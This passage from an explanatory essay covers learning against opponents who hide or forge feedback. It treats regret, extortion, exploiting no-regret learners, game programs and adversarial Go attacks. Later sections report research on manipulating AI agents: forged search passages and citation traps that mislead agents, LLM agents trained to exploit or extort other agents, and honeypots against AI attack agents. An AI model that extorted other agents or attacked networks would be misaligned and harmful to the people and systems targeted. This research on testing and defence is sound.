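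The last formula gives a loss of about eight million, but nobody can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. Constants could reverse the order of rows that are close together, such as the second and third. The comparison also depends on how much the forger can change. By these formulas, falsification of about 430 causes the same loss as the delay of 100 rounds.

Over more rounds, a delay does less harm relative to the maximum payoff. In a million rounds, the agent loses about 1% of that maximum to the same delay, down from 10%. But if the forger keeps falsifying at the same rate, C rises to 200,000 and the agent can still lose about 40%.

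### Opponents who react

Ordinary regret compares the agent's total with what another action would have earned against the same opponent moves. But a real opponent would have reacted to the other action. Arora and colleagues therefore defined policy regret, which compares the agent's total with what it would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that action.

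The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose robbers decide in advance that if the first van goes north, they will ambush both routes every day from then on, and if it goes south, they will leave for good. The company tosses a coin and sends the first van north. On every later day it loses its load whichever route it picks, so its ordinary regret stays at zero. Its policy regret is nearly 10,000, because it would have lost nothing by always going south.

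No learning rule can prevent this. The outcome depends on the company's first choice, which it makes before it has learned anything. If it favours one route for the first van, the robbers can pick that route as the trigger. Averaged over the coin toss, policy regret is about 5,000, and it grows in proportion to T. Arora and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory.

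An agent can even achieve low ordinary regret by provoking its opponent. Arora and colleagues describe such an agent as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". If one action makes the opponent punish every action equally in the next round, an agent that keeps choosing that action will do badly but have almost no regret.

The position is better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The agent can then keep the same action for τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and treat the average payoff as a single result. After the first m rounds, the opponent is reacting only to that action, so the agent learns how he responds to it. If R(J) is the ordinary regret over J rounds, policy regret is at most

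τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With two actions, blocks of 50 rounds and an opponent who remembers five rounds, the three terms are roughly 1,000, 1,000 and 50. Their total is far more than 141 but only about a fifth of T. With the best block length, policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

An agent that repeats the same action for 50 rounds is easy to predict, which is dangerous against an opponent like Isaacs's bomber. The guarantee doesn't measure this danger, because it compares the agent only with one that never changes its action.

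### Extortion

An agent that learns how its opponent reacts can learn to give in to him. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can exploit a partner who adjusts his play to raise his own payoff. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0.

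Press and Dyson proved that a player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs by reacting only to the previous round, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortioner uses this to take most of the gain from cooperation. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested a computer program that never cooperates after its partner defects. The program cooperates with probability 9/13 after both players cooperate, and with probability 7/13 after it defects against a cooperating partner.

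Against a partner who always cooperates, let c be the share of rounds in which the program cooperates. In the long run,

c = (9/13)c + (7/13)(1 − c),

so c = 7/11. The partner gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11. The program gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11.

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
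|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In this repeated prisoner's dilemma, the extortioner gains 3 points above the payoff for mutual defection for every 1 point the partner gains above it. The partner does best by always cooperating, but he still gets less than the 3 points per round he would get from a fair opponent. All his feedback is true, so checking it would not protect him.

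A learner with low ordinary regret would not give in to the extortioner. If it treats his moves as fixed, defecting always scores higher, with 5 instead of 3 when he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when he defects. It therefore learns to defect, and both players end up with about 1. A learner that repeats each action for a long block of rounds would see how the extortioner reacts and find that cooperating yields 1.91 while defecting yields 1. It would then cooperate, which improves its own payoff but also gives the extortioner the cooperation he wants.

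Refusing can still be worthwhile if the extortioner might change his behaviour. Each round of defection earns the partner 0.91 less than giving in would, and each later round of fair cooperation would earn him 1.09 more. Nine fair rounds would therefore make up for ten rounds of refusal. Against a program that never changes, refusal only lowers the partner's payoff.

### How people respond to extortion

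Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a program that was either extortionate or generous. Both kinds of program rewarded full cooperation, but the students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged €0.192 a round and the strong generous program €0.237.

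The students may have been slow to work out the program's strategy, but this doesn't explain why they cooperated more with generous programs that were just as complicated. More than half said equality had affected their decisions. Cooperating 10% less against the strong extortioner cost a student €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029.

People don't always resist extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. They may have seen little point in punishing a machine. The balance of power matters too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players earned an average of 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1.

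In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In other games, cooperation broke down.

### Exploiting what a learner remembers

An opponent can exploit a learner's memory even when the learner has no regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives an example in which the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. In the version below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

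| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent announced a mixed strategy and the learner chose its best reply, the opponent could get at most 0 a round, which is called the opponent's Stackelberg value.

Now suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds. Left gives the learner 0.1 a round, so its total reaches 500, while Mid falls to −5,000 and Right stays at 0. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 a round and drops below Right after 500 rounds. Mid now gains 1 a round, but it needs 5,000 rounds to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 4,500 rounds, and the opponent gets 2 a round, or 9,000 in total.

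The learner finishes with a total of 0. Playing only Mid or only Right would also have earned 0, and playing only Left would have lost 4,500, so the learner has no regret. But it could have earned about 4,500 more by playing Mid in the rounds where it played Right.

Deng and colleagues show that this schedule works against any learner that nearly always chooses the action with the best record, as common versions of Exp3 do. The opponent doesn't need to watch the learner, because he can work out the learner's totals from his own moves.

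Swap regret, a stronger measure, detects this mistake. It measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each action it used with the best alternative for those same rounds. In the example, replacing Right with Mid gives the extra 4,500. If the learner keeps swap regret low, the opponent can't get much more than the Stackelberg value. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. A rule with low swap regret is therefore worth considering when the agent has three or more actions and shares some interests with its opponent.

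A learner with low swap regret can help an opponent who doesn't know the game. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the opponent can quickly find his best fixed strategy against such a learner. In the same example, the number of rounds he needs grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner instead chooses actions by their past total payoffs.

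### Steering language models

LLM agents can exploit learners too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to influence how other agents learned in repeated games. The trained models exploited their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, and steered them towards cooperation in other games. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a no-regret learner should be safe in the long run, but the exploited models probably had no such guarantee.

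Agents may be open to extortion even if their designers never retrain them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against a varied set of opponents, and the agents learned to adapt to each opponent during play. Other agents could then learn to extort them. But when two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An opponent that isn't learning would not respond to this pressure.

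*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a prisoner's dilemma tournament that pitted language models against 240 well-known strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies and adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy during a game. But nobody had designed these strategies to exploit the models, and adapting quickly to an opponent also makes an agent vulnerable to extortion.

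## Preparing strategies that depend less on feedback

An opponent can lure or extort an agent only if the agent changes its behaviour in response to what it observes. The agent can avoid this by working out a strategy beforehand that does acceptably well whatever the opponent hides or fakes, and keeping to it.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two sites each night, the first worth 3 and the second worth 1. A thief picks one site and gains its value if the guard isn't there. The guard never learns anything about the thief.

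If she always watches the first site, a thief who knows this takes 1 every night from the second. If she tosses a coin, he goes to the first site and takes 1.5 a night on average. Let p be the probability that she watches the first site. Her average loss is 3(1 − p) if he goes there and p if he goes to the second. Raising p lowers one loss and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

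3(1 − p) = p, so p = 3/4.

She then loses an average of 3/4 per night wherever he goes. This is her minimax strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case average loss. Like the ship evading Isaacs's bomber, she uses a mixed strategy.

No strategy can guarantee her a smaller average loss, because the thief can also choose at random. If he goes to the first site one night in four, he gains 3/4 on average whichever site she watches. He should usually pick the less valuable site because she is usually watching the other one.

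The thief can't gain by hiding his movements or forging reports of them, because the guard doesn't use such reports. But she still has to keep her random choices secret and know what the sites are worth, so he might profit by forging an inventory. If the second site is really worth 2 and she undervalues it, he can take an average of 1.5 a night there. With the right values, she would watch the first site 60% of the time and lose an average of only 1.2 a night.

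### What the guard gives up against a careless thief

A careless thief might go to the first site every night. The minimax guard still loses 3/4 a night on average, or about 75 over a hundred nights. A guard who noticed the habit could stay at the first site and lose nothing.

She could compromise by watching the first site 90% of the time. Her loss to the careless thief would fall from 0.75 to 0.3 a night, but the most a clever thief could take would rise from 0.75 to 0.9.

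The habit might be bait, but luring her to the first site gains him little. Once she has moved there for good, he gives up the 3/4 he could otherwise expect on every further night he goes there. When he switches to the second site, he gains 1 a night, only 1/4 more than he could otherwise expect, so he needs three thefts to make up for each night of bait. If he lures her to the second site instead, a single theft from the first gains him 3 and makes up for three nights of bait. She should therefore demand much stronger evidence before leaving the more valuable first site than before staying there.

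With a low-regret learning rule, she would automatically exploit the careless thief and still lose little more than 3/4 a night in the long run, provided she gets true reports of what he stole.

### How programs play when information is hidden

In chess, a program can judge a position from the board alone. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on which other hands the player would have bet with. Suppose there is 100 in the pot and a player bets another 100. Her opponent can pay 100 to see her cards, and he gains 200 if she is bluffing. If one in three of her bets is a bluff, paying earns him

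1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0,

so he does equally well whether he pays or folds. If she never bluffed, he could safely fold every time, and if half her bets were bluffs, he would gain 50 on average by paying.

Programs learn such proportions through self-play, playing against copies of themselves and shifting towards choices that win. If one copy bluffs too much, the others learn to call its bluffs, and it learns to bluff less. The learning can also cycle, as when rock-paper-scissors players keep switching to whatever beats the last move. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to damp these cycles by penalising predictable play. Training starts with strong penalties and large changes to the strategy, then reduces both over time.

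Programs reached the top level of play in poker first. In 2017 Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player poker, partly by making unusually large bets that top players were not using at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Pluribus later succeeded at six-player tables, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

Poker players hide relatively little from each other, because a player of Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 hands. In Stratego, a board game of war, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but its opponents did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it won.

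Newer programs also account for hidden information. In fog-of-war chess, a player sees only the squares her pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that lists every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million. Before each move, it samples up to a few hundred of these positions and computes an approximate equilibrium. It also accounts for which positions the opponent might think possible, which lets it bluff.

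Stratego has too many possible positions to list. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, uses a network trained on its own games to guess the hidden pieces. It then simulates how the game might continue after each candidate move and adjusts its choice.

The adjustment has to be small. Sokota and colleagues measured the program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Looking ahead raised its rating by 123 points. When they removed the penalty for departing from the trained strategy, it rated 362 points below the version that did not look ahead. They explain that the search then exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents don't share. An agent that trusts its model of an opponent too much can therefore do worse than an agent with no model.

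### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ataraxos played its main match in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. He also earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos then played visitors to the 2025 world championship. A separate program built the same way played Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

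Obscuro played the top-ranked player on chess.com in about August 2024, although Zhang and Sandholm published the match in 2025. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested a program in a faster game. Its players move armies every half second and see only their own territory and the cells around it.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score (a draw counts half) |
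|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Weaker human players | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Previous best program | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85% |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa, widely considered the best player ever | 189 | 0 | 67 | 74% |
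| Generals.io | shimatetsu, the other highest-rated player | 32 | 0 | 18 | 64% |

Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro was probably the better player, but not by how much. If the games were independent, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Some losses are unavoidable with a mixed strategy, because it sometimes leaves the wrong place open. The guard, for example, leaves her valuable site unwatched one night in four. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect equilibrium player would occasionally lose to an opponent who moved at random, although Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against one.

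Obscuro also randomises less than its own calculations suggest. It chooses among at most three moves, and only when it rates this as safe. The restricted version scored 70% against one that randomised more freely, probably because the calculations are approximate and some of the rarer moves are mistakes. But the other version didn't try to predict Obscuro's moves, so the test doesn't show how much an opponent who had studied them could gain from Obscuro's predictability.

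### AlphaStar and the repeated raid

In the war game StarCraft II, players have to scout to see what their opponents are doing. DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of rival versions, then selected the final versions from the mixture of strategies that was hardest to exploit within the league. AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa five games to none each in December 2018, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

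MaNa won a live rematch against AlphaStar in January 2019. AlphaStar's army was marching towards his base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. According to The Escapist, the program brought its entire army home, although the raiders were no serious threat. MaNa repeated the raid and kept drawing the army back. An army that needs two minutes to reach the enemy will never get there if a raid recalls it every minute.

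AlphaStar correctly observed enemy units in its base, but it responded predictably and with far too much force, which let MaNa control the movements of its large army by risking a few units. Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, claims in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that his program does not overcorrect in this way when its most valuable piece is exposed.

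This was only one game, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the losing version as a prototype trained for just seven days. Unlike the version that won in December, it could see only what was on its screen. According to a comment in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, MaNa said that the raid did not win him the match. The game is good evidence that this version had a weakness, but weaker evidence that the weakness decided the result.

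### Gaps that self-play leaves in Go

Both players in Go see the whole board, so no one can beat a Go program by concealing or forging its observations. Any weakness must therefore be in its strategy.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into positions where the attacker could capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

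In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues define a strategy's exploitability as the amount by which the best possible opponent's gain would exceed the minimax value. For example, the guard who tosses a coin loses up to 1.5 a night and the minimax value is 0.75, so her exploitability is 0.75. Nobody can calculate exploitability for a game as large as Go, but a successful attack gives a lower bound.

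Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly every earlier attack, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a lower search setting.
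- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring-shaped attacks.

The third result suggests that the original network design did not cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. Newer defences may work better than these three.

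The Go results are a reason for caution about Ataraxos. The designers of the attacker that beat KataGo could train it against a copy of KataGo for as long as they were willing to pay. Niemeijer had only twenty games against Ataraxos, so his defeat doesn't show that it lacks a similar weakness.

### How far the results carry over

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems with "fast, accurate simulators". Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, which would take a person more than 9,000 years of nonstop play at half an hour a game. A general may get only a few exercises before a war.

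A real opponent can also make moves that were never in the simulator. Suppose the guard's first site has a storeroom worth 2 that she doesn't know about. The thief can take 2 from it every night. If she had known, she would have watched the main site 60% of the time and the storeroom 40%, and held him to an average of 1.2 a night. She would also have stopped watching the site worth 1, so a move missing from the model can make her waste effort guarding against the moves she does know about.

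Games also give players some reliably accurate feedback. When two Stratego pieces fight, both players see what each piece is. In Generals.io, a scoreboard shows the true size of each side's army and territory, and the program uses it to infer what is happening out of sight.

Obscuro's method depends on this honesty. It discards every position that conflicts with an observation, so one forged observation could make it discard the true position. A program could instead keep every position that would be possible if one observation were false, as with the three power meters. But in a long game the number of possible positions would grow quickly, and a forger would choose the lie that left the most harmful ones.

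The game results are therefore strong evidence that a prepared strategy can cope with hidden information and bluffing when the rules are known. They provide almost no evidence about whether it can cope with forged observations, because no player in these games could forge one.

### Reserves, reversible steps and plans for several cases

When a designer can't simulate the opponent, there are simpler ways to need less feedback.

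A reserve lets an agent wait until the opponent has committed to a move. Suppose an enemy will attack one of three towns, and it takes four units to stop him. Defending every town in advance takes twelve. If one unit can hold a town until help arrives, the defender needs only six, with one in each town and three in a central reserve. The defender no longer needs to know the enemy's plans, only where the attack is happening, which is harder to hide. But the news and the reserve must both arrive before the town falls, and a feint can still draw the reserve to the wrong place. The defender should send only as many units as the attack requires. AlphaStar could have left a few units at home and continued its own attack with the rest.

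An agent that holds a reserve also gives up opportunities to use it. In Generals.io, capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every two turns, so the player needs 80 to 100 turns to recover those units. Straka and colleagues note that the player is weaker in the meantime and has to choose a moment when the opponent can't take advantage. A player who never spends the reserve avoids this risk but falls behind in production.

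Reversible steps limit the damage when an observation turns out to be false. Suppose a water company hears that someone has poisoned a reservoir. It can drain the reservoir at once, or close a valve and use another supply until it has tested the water. If the report is false, draining wastes $200,000 and closing the valve costs $20,000. If the report is true, both keep people safe, but closing the valve first costs $30,000 more. With p as the probability that the report is true, closing the valve is cheaper on average if

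180,000 × (1 − p) > 30,000 × p,

or p below about 86%. The company can act on a doubtful report this way, but it still needs a true test result in the end. If the poisoner can also forge the test, the company may reopen the valve. If he can only send false reports, he can still cost it $20,000 each time.

The third option is a plan that works under several hypotheses, so the agent doesn't need to find out which is true. Suppose a relief convoy has to cross a river. Lorries will get through 95% of the time if the bridge is standing, but never if it isn't. Boats will get through 70% of the time either way. Lorries are better if the chance that the bridge is standing is above 74%. But if the enemy controls every report about the bridge, the planner can't reliably estimate that chance, and doesn't need to if the convoy uses boats.

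That guarantee covers only the hypotheses the planner thought of. If the enemy has mined the river, the boats may do no better than the lorries. A colleague who plays the enemy and tries to stop the convoy may think of the mines before it sets out.

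## Testing AI agents in surroundings that deceive them

Researchers have to give an AI agent false observations to find out how it copes with them. Almost any agent will fail if it receives enough of them, so a useful test has to measure how much they affected the agent's performance.

Suppose a firm tests a research assistant by tampering with its search tool, and the assistant answers 70 questions in 100 correctly. The tampering had almost no effect if the assistant gets 72 right without it, but made errors six times as common if the assistant normally gets 95 right. The firm therefore needs a baseline score without tampering, and questions whose true answers it knows. It should also vary the amount of tampering, because an assistant that withstands one false result in ten may fail at three in ten. Finally, it has to check that the assistant used the search tool, because an assistant that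 answers from memory will seem immune to false results it never saw.

### Forged passages

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 11,000 trials on agents built on five models from 2024. A program between each agent and its tools altered what the tools returned. It worked from saved copies of the data, so changes on the live web could not affect the results.

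In one experiment, the agents judged 150 claims from a public fact-checking collection, so the researchers knew the right answers. Each agent searched for evidence and received ten passages, some of them forged.

| Forged passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts, all agents | Best agent | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 4.7% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 40.2% | 29.3% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 43.3% | 73.2% |
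| 5 | 57.9% | 36.2% | 76.2% |

A single forged passage accounts for 32 of the 50 percentage points. Nine genuine passages may not outweigh one forgery as easily as nine accurate thermometers in a tank would outweigh a false one, because the genuine passages may discuss a subject without settling the claim. A forger writes his passage to settle it, so it may be the only one the agent finds that answers its question directly.

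The percentages leave out cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict. This is fair to an agent that admits it doesn't know, but it can exaggerate the rise in errors. If an agent gives a verdict on 75 of 100 claims and gets 30 wrong, its error rate is 40% by this measure, though it was wrong about only 30% of the claims.

The style of the forgery also mattered. Passages written like neutral news reports led agents to wrong verdicts 55% of the time, compared with 42% for formal passages full of citations and 37% for rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has taught agents to distrust text that tries hard to persuade.

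Agents also reportedly rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5% compared with 6.8%). An opponent could exploit this by making a true report sound uncertain. But the evidence is thin. For example, Llama 3's error rates of 26.7% and 6.7% correspond to four errors and one error, each out of fifteen claims.

### Forged links

In another experiment, the agents followed references through a collection of nearly 10,000 real scientific papers. The researchers added fake papers whose references led in a circle or to a dead end. Each task allowed only ten tool calls, and an agent could waste them by following these references even if it believed nothing in the fake papers.

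The researchers also counted the runs in which an agent both retrieved a paper and followed a reference.

| Agent's model | Entered the trap, all runs | Runs that followed references | Entered the trap, those runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
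| Llama 3 | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |

Llama 3 looks the safest in the column for all runs, but it followed a reference in only eight runs and entered the trap in seven of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate doubles when the idle runs are excluded. The check is stricter than it needs to be. GPT-4o entered the trap in about 424 runs but passed the check in only 201, so an agent could evidently reach a fake paper without first following a reference.

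The experiment's baseline is less useful. No agent entered a trap in the undisturbed runs, but those runs contained no fake papers that could trap one. Comparing how often the agents finished their tasks with and without the traps would be more informative.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false content and resistance to false links are separate abilities. They trained a statistical model to predict which runs would fall for one kind of attack, then tested it on the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

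Their results show that passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. They go further and claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but the results don't support this. If we leave out Llama 3, which they treat as untested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks.

### The same test on newer models

The researchers repeated both experiments on five newer models, with up to 100 valid runs each. When half the passages were forged, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, down from 58% for the older models. The newer agents entered 73% of the traps, the same share as the older agents excluding Llama 3, but fake papers took up 36% of their steps, down from 54%.

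Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts, at 26%, but still entered 58% of the traps. GPT-5.2 gave the second fewest wrong verdicts, at 39%, and entered the fewest traps, at 51%. The same two models therefore did best against both false content and false links, although five models are too few to establish a pattern. The repeat has no undisturbed baseline, so some of the 42.5% may be ordinary mistakes. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

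The researchers controlled every source these agents could consult, so the experiments measure how sceptical an agent is of its only evidence. An agent with a second source that nobody had tampered with might do much better.

### Correction from one round to the next

In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate tools but slanted starting material. In one example, an agent has to decide whether a financial product is worth buying, and the seller's description stresses its high return. The agent can use its tools to find out that the price is volatile and the product is hard to sell. In each of the 112 tasks, which came from 16 fields, the tools gave access to facts that contradicted the slant.

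The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and used four feedback methods. With ReAct, an agent revises its plan after each tool result. Self-Refine adds a step in which the model criticises its own plan, and Reflexion adds a written reflection on everything that has happened so far. With CRITIC, the agent looks up more information from independent sources.

The researchers counted how many of the planted errors each round of feedback corrected. The table applies their rates to 1,000 errors.

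| Round | Share of remaining errors corrected | Errors left | Errors left if every round corrected 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 471 | 292 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 437 | 157 |

About 44% of the errors survive three rounds. If every round had matched the first round's rate of 46%, only 16% would have survived, and a fourth round would have left fewer than 100 errors. At the measured rates, getting down to 100 would take about twenty more rounds after the third, even if the rate stopped falling at 7%.

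Even without slanted material, the same four kinds of agent reached the seller's preferred conclusion about 8.5% of the time, so some of these decisions would have gone the seller's way anyway. The rates also depend on how skilfully the material is slanted. Text written specifically to survive the first round cut the share corrected in that round to 21%, averaged over a wider set of agents and models.

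### Are the surviving errors just harder?

The correction rate could fall even if every round is equally good, because the easy errors are corrected first. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of correction in every round, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. Then the first round corrects 46% of all the errors, the second corrects 10% of those left, and the third corrects only 3% of those still left.

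To test this explanation, Zang and colleagues forced the agents to keep the error through one chosen round and let the other rounds run normally. Doing this in the first round raised the share of errors that reached the final decision by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the second round and 3.8 for the third.

With the first round disabled, about 73% of the errors remained after the agents' other two rounds. A single round as good as the first would have left only 54%. Harder cases explain some of the fall in performance after the first round. At their usual rates, the two later rounds would have left 81% of the errors, so they did a little better when they also had the easy errors to deal with.

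The 29.9 points may overstate the first round's importance. Forcing an agent to keep an error also repeats the error in its record, which could make the error harder to correct later.

Replacing the error with its correction in the first round lowered the final share of wrong decisions by 13.7 points, and replacing it later had less effect. Even with the first-round correction, about 30% of decisions were wrong, probably because the slanted material remained and could mislead the agent again.

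A further experiment varied when the agent saw the same slanted material, always with the same number of feedback rounds to follow. The material determined the outcome in 43.5% of cases when the agent saw it before planning, but in only 29.9% when the agent saw it after the third round. An agent that has already made a plan without the slanted material is harder to mislead, so its tendency to stick to an early plan protects it when that plan is sound.

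### Trimmed history and added evidence

An agent's record of its earlier plans seems to be part of the problem. Zang and colleagues changed the agents' memories and, separately, the results their tools returned.

| Condition | Final decisions that followed the planted error |
|---|---|
| Full history, agent searches as usual | 43.5% |
| Only the latest round kept | 30.7% |
| Full history, with support for the error made neutral | 27.2% |
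| Tools return no contrary evidence | 58.8% |
| Tools return all the contrary evidence they hold | 18.3% |

Trimming the history is the easiest of these to copy, because the designer doesn't have to know which entries are wrong. But many agents need their history. The helmsman whose readings came late stayed on course only because he remembered his earlier corrections. Making the false entries neutral worked slightly better, but the researchers could do this only because they had planted the error themselves.

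The contrary evidence made the largest difference. When the agents searched as usual, they often didn't retrieve the available facts that could have corrected them. Correction works best before the agent takes its first step, so a designer could require the agent to look for reasons against its plan at that point.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka saw a related habit in the grid game with noisy observations. The stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then mostly moved. Scanning used energy, so it made sense to limit it somewhat, but conditions shifted every 25 steps and early observations went out of date.

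### Attack tests without a defender

An AI agent that attacks a computer network also depends on feedback. Here the opponent who can falsify its observations is the network's defender.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Frontier models have completed some of these ranges, but as of July 2026 the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

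That omission favours an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose each attempt to break in has a 10% chance of success. An agent that can make 30 attempts without consequences gets in 96% of the time. Now suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting a defender, who shuts the agent out. On any attempt, the agent gets in with probability 0.1 and is shut out with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Its chance of getting in before it is shut out is

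0.1/(0.1 + 0.18) = 36%.

The agent's skill is the same in both cases, but the defender has made its feedback expensive.

### Decoys beside the real target

Several experiments have added a defender who uses decoys, often honeypots, which are fake services that attract attackers and record what they do.

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet against simulated company networks. The attacker stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of ten under each of three decoy strategies. Ten trials per condition are too few to establish whether the decoys helped. An attacker with a 20% chance of success, with or without decoys, would still fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. Even if we pool the three strategies, both successes would fall among the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time if decoys made no difference.

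The attacker spent 88–92% of its commands on decoys, which is better evidence that they distracted it. But it also failed in eight of the ten trials that had no decoys.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight publicly available attack tools, each with two language models and three runs per pairing. Their decoy adapted its answers to what the attacker had tried, while the real weakness stayed open beside it. With the decoy, successful attacks fell from 46 of 48 to 38. Two tools running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight lost successes. Tools running on Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without the decoy and 16 of 18 with it.

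In nine runs, the decoy tricked the agent into handing over the access key for its own language model. Some models recognised the request as a trick and refused. In one tool, the key was safe even if the agent was deceived, because the designers had put it where the agent's tools couldn't reach it.

### Adding a control group

A defender who installs decoys may also fix the weakness, so a fall in successful attacks doesn't show that deception caused the drop. Ghifiardi separated the two effects in *Optional Traps*, a study from November 2026. A small language model attacked a mock records service that exposed a real access key. One condition left the weakness alone, another closed it, and the third replaced the real key with a fake one and blocked any visitor who used it.

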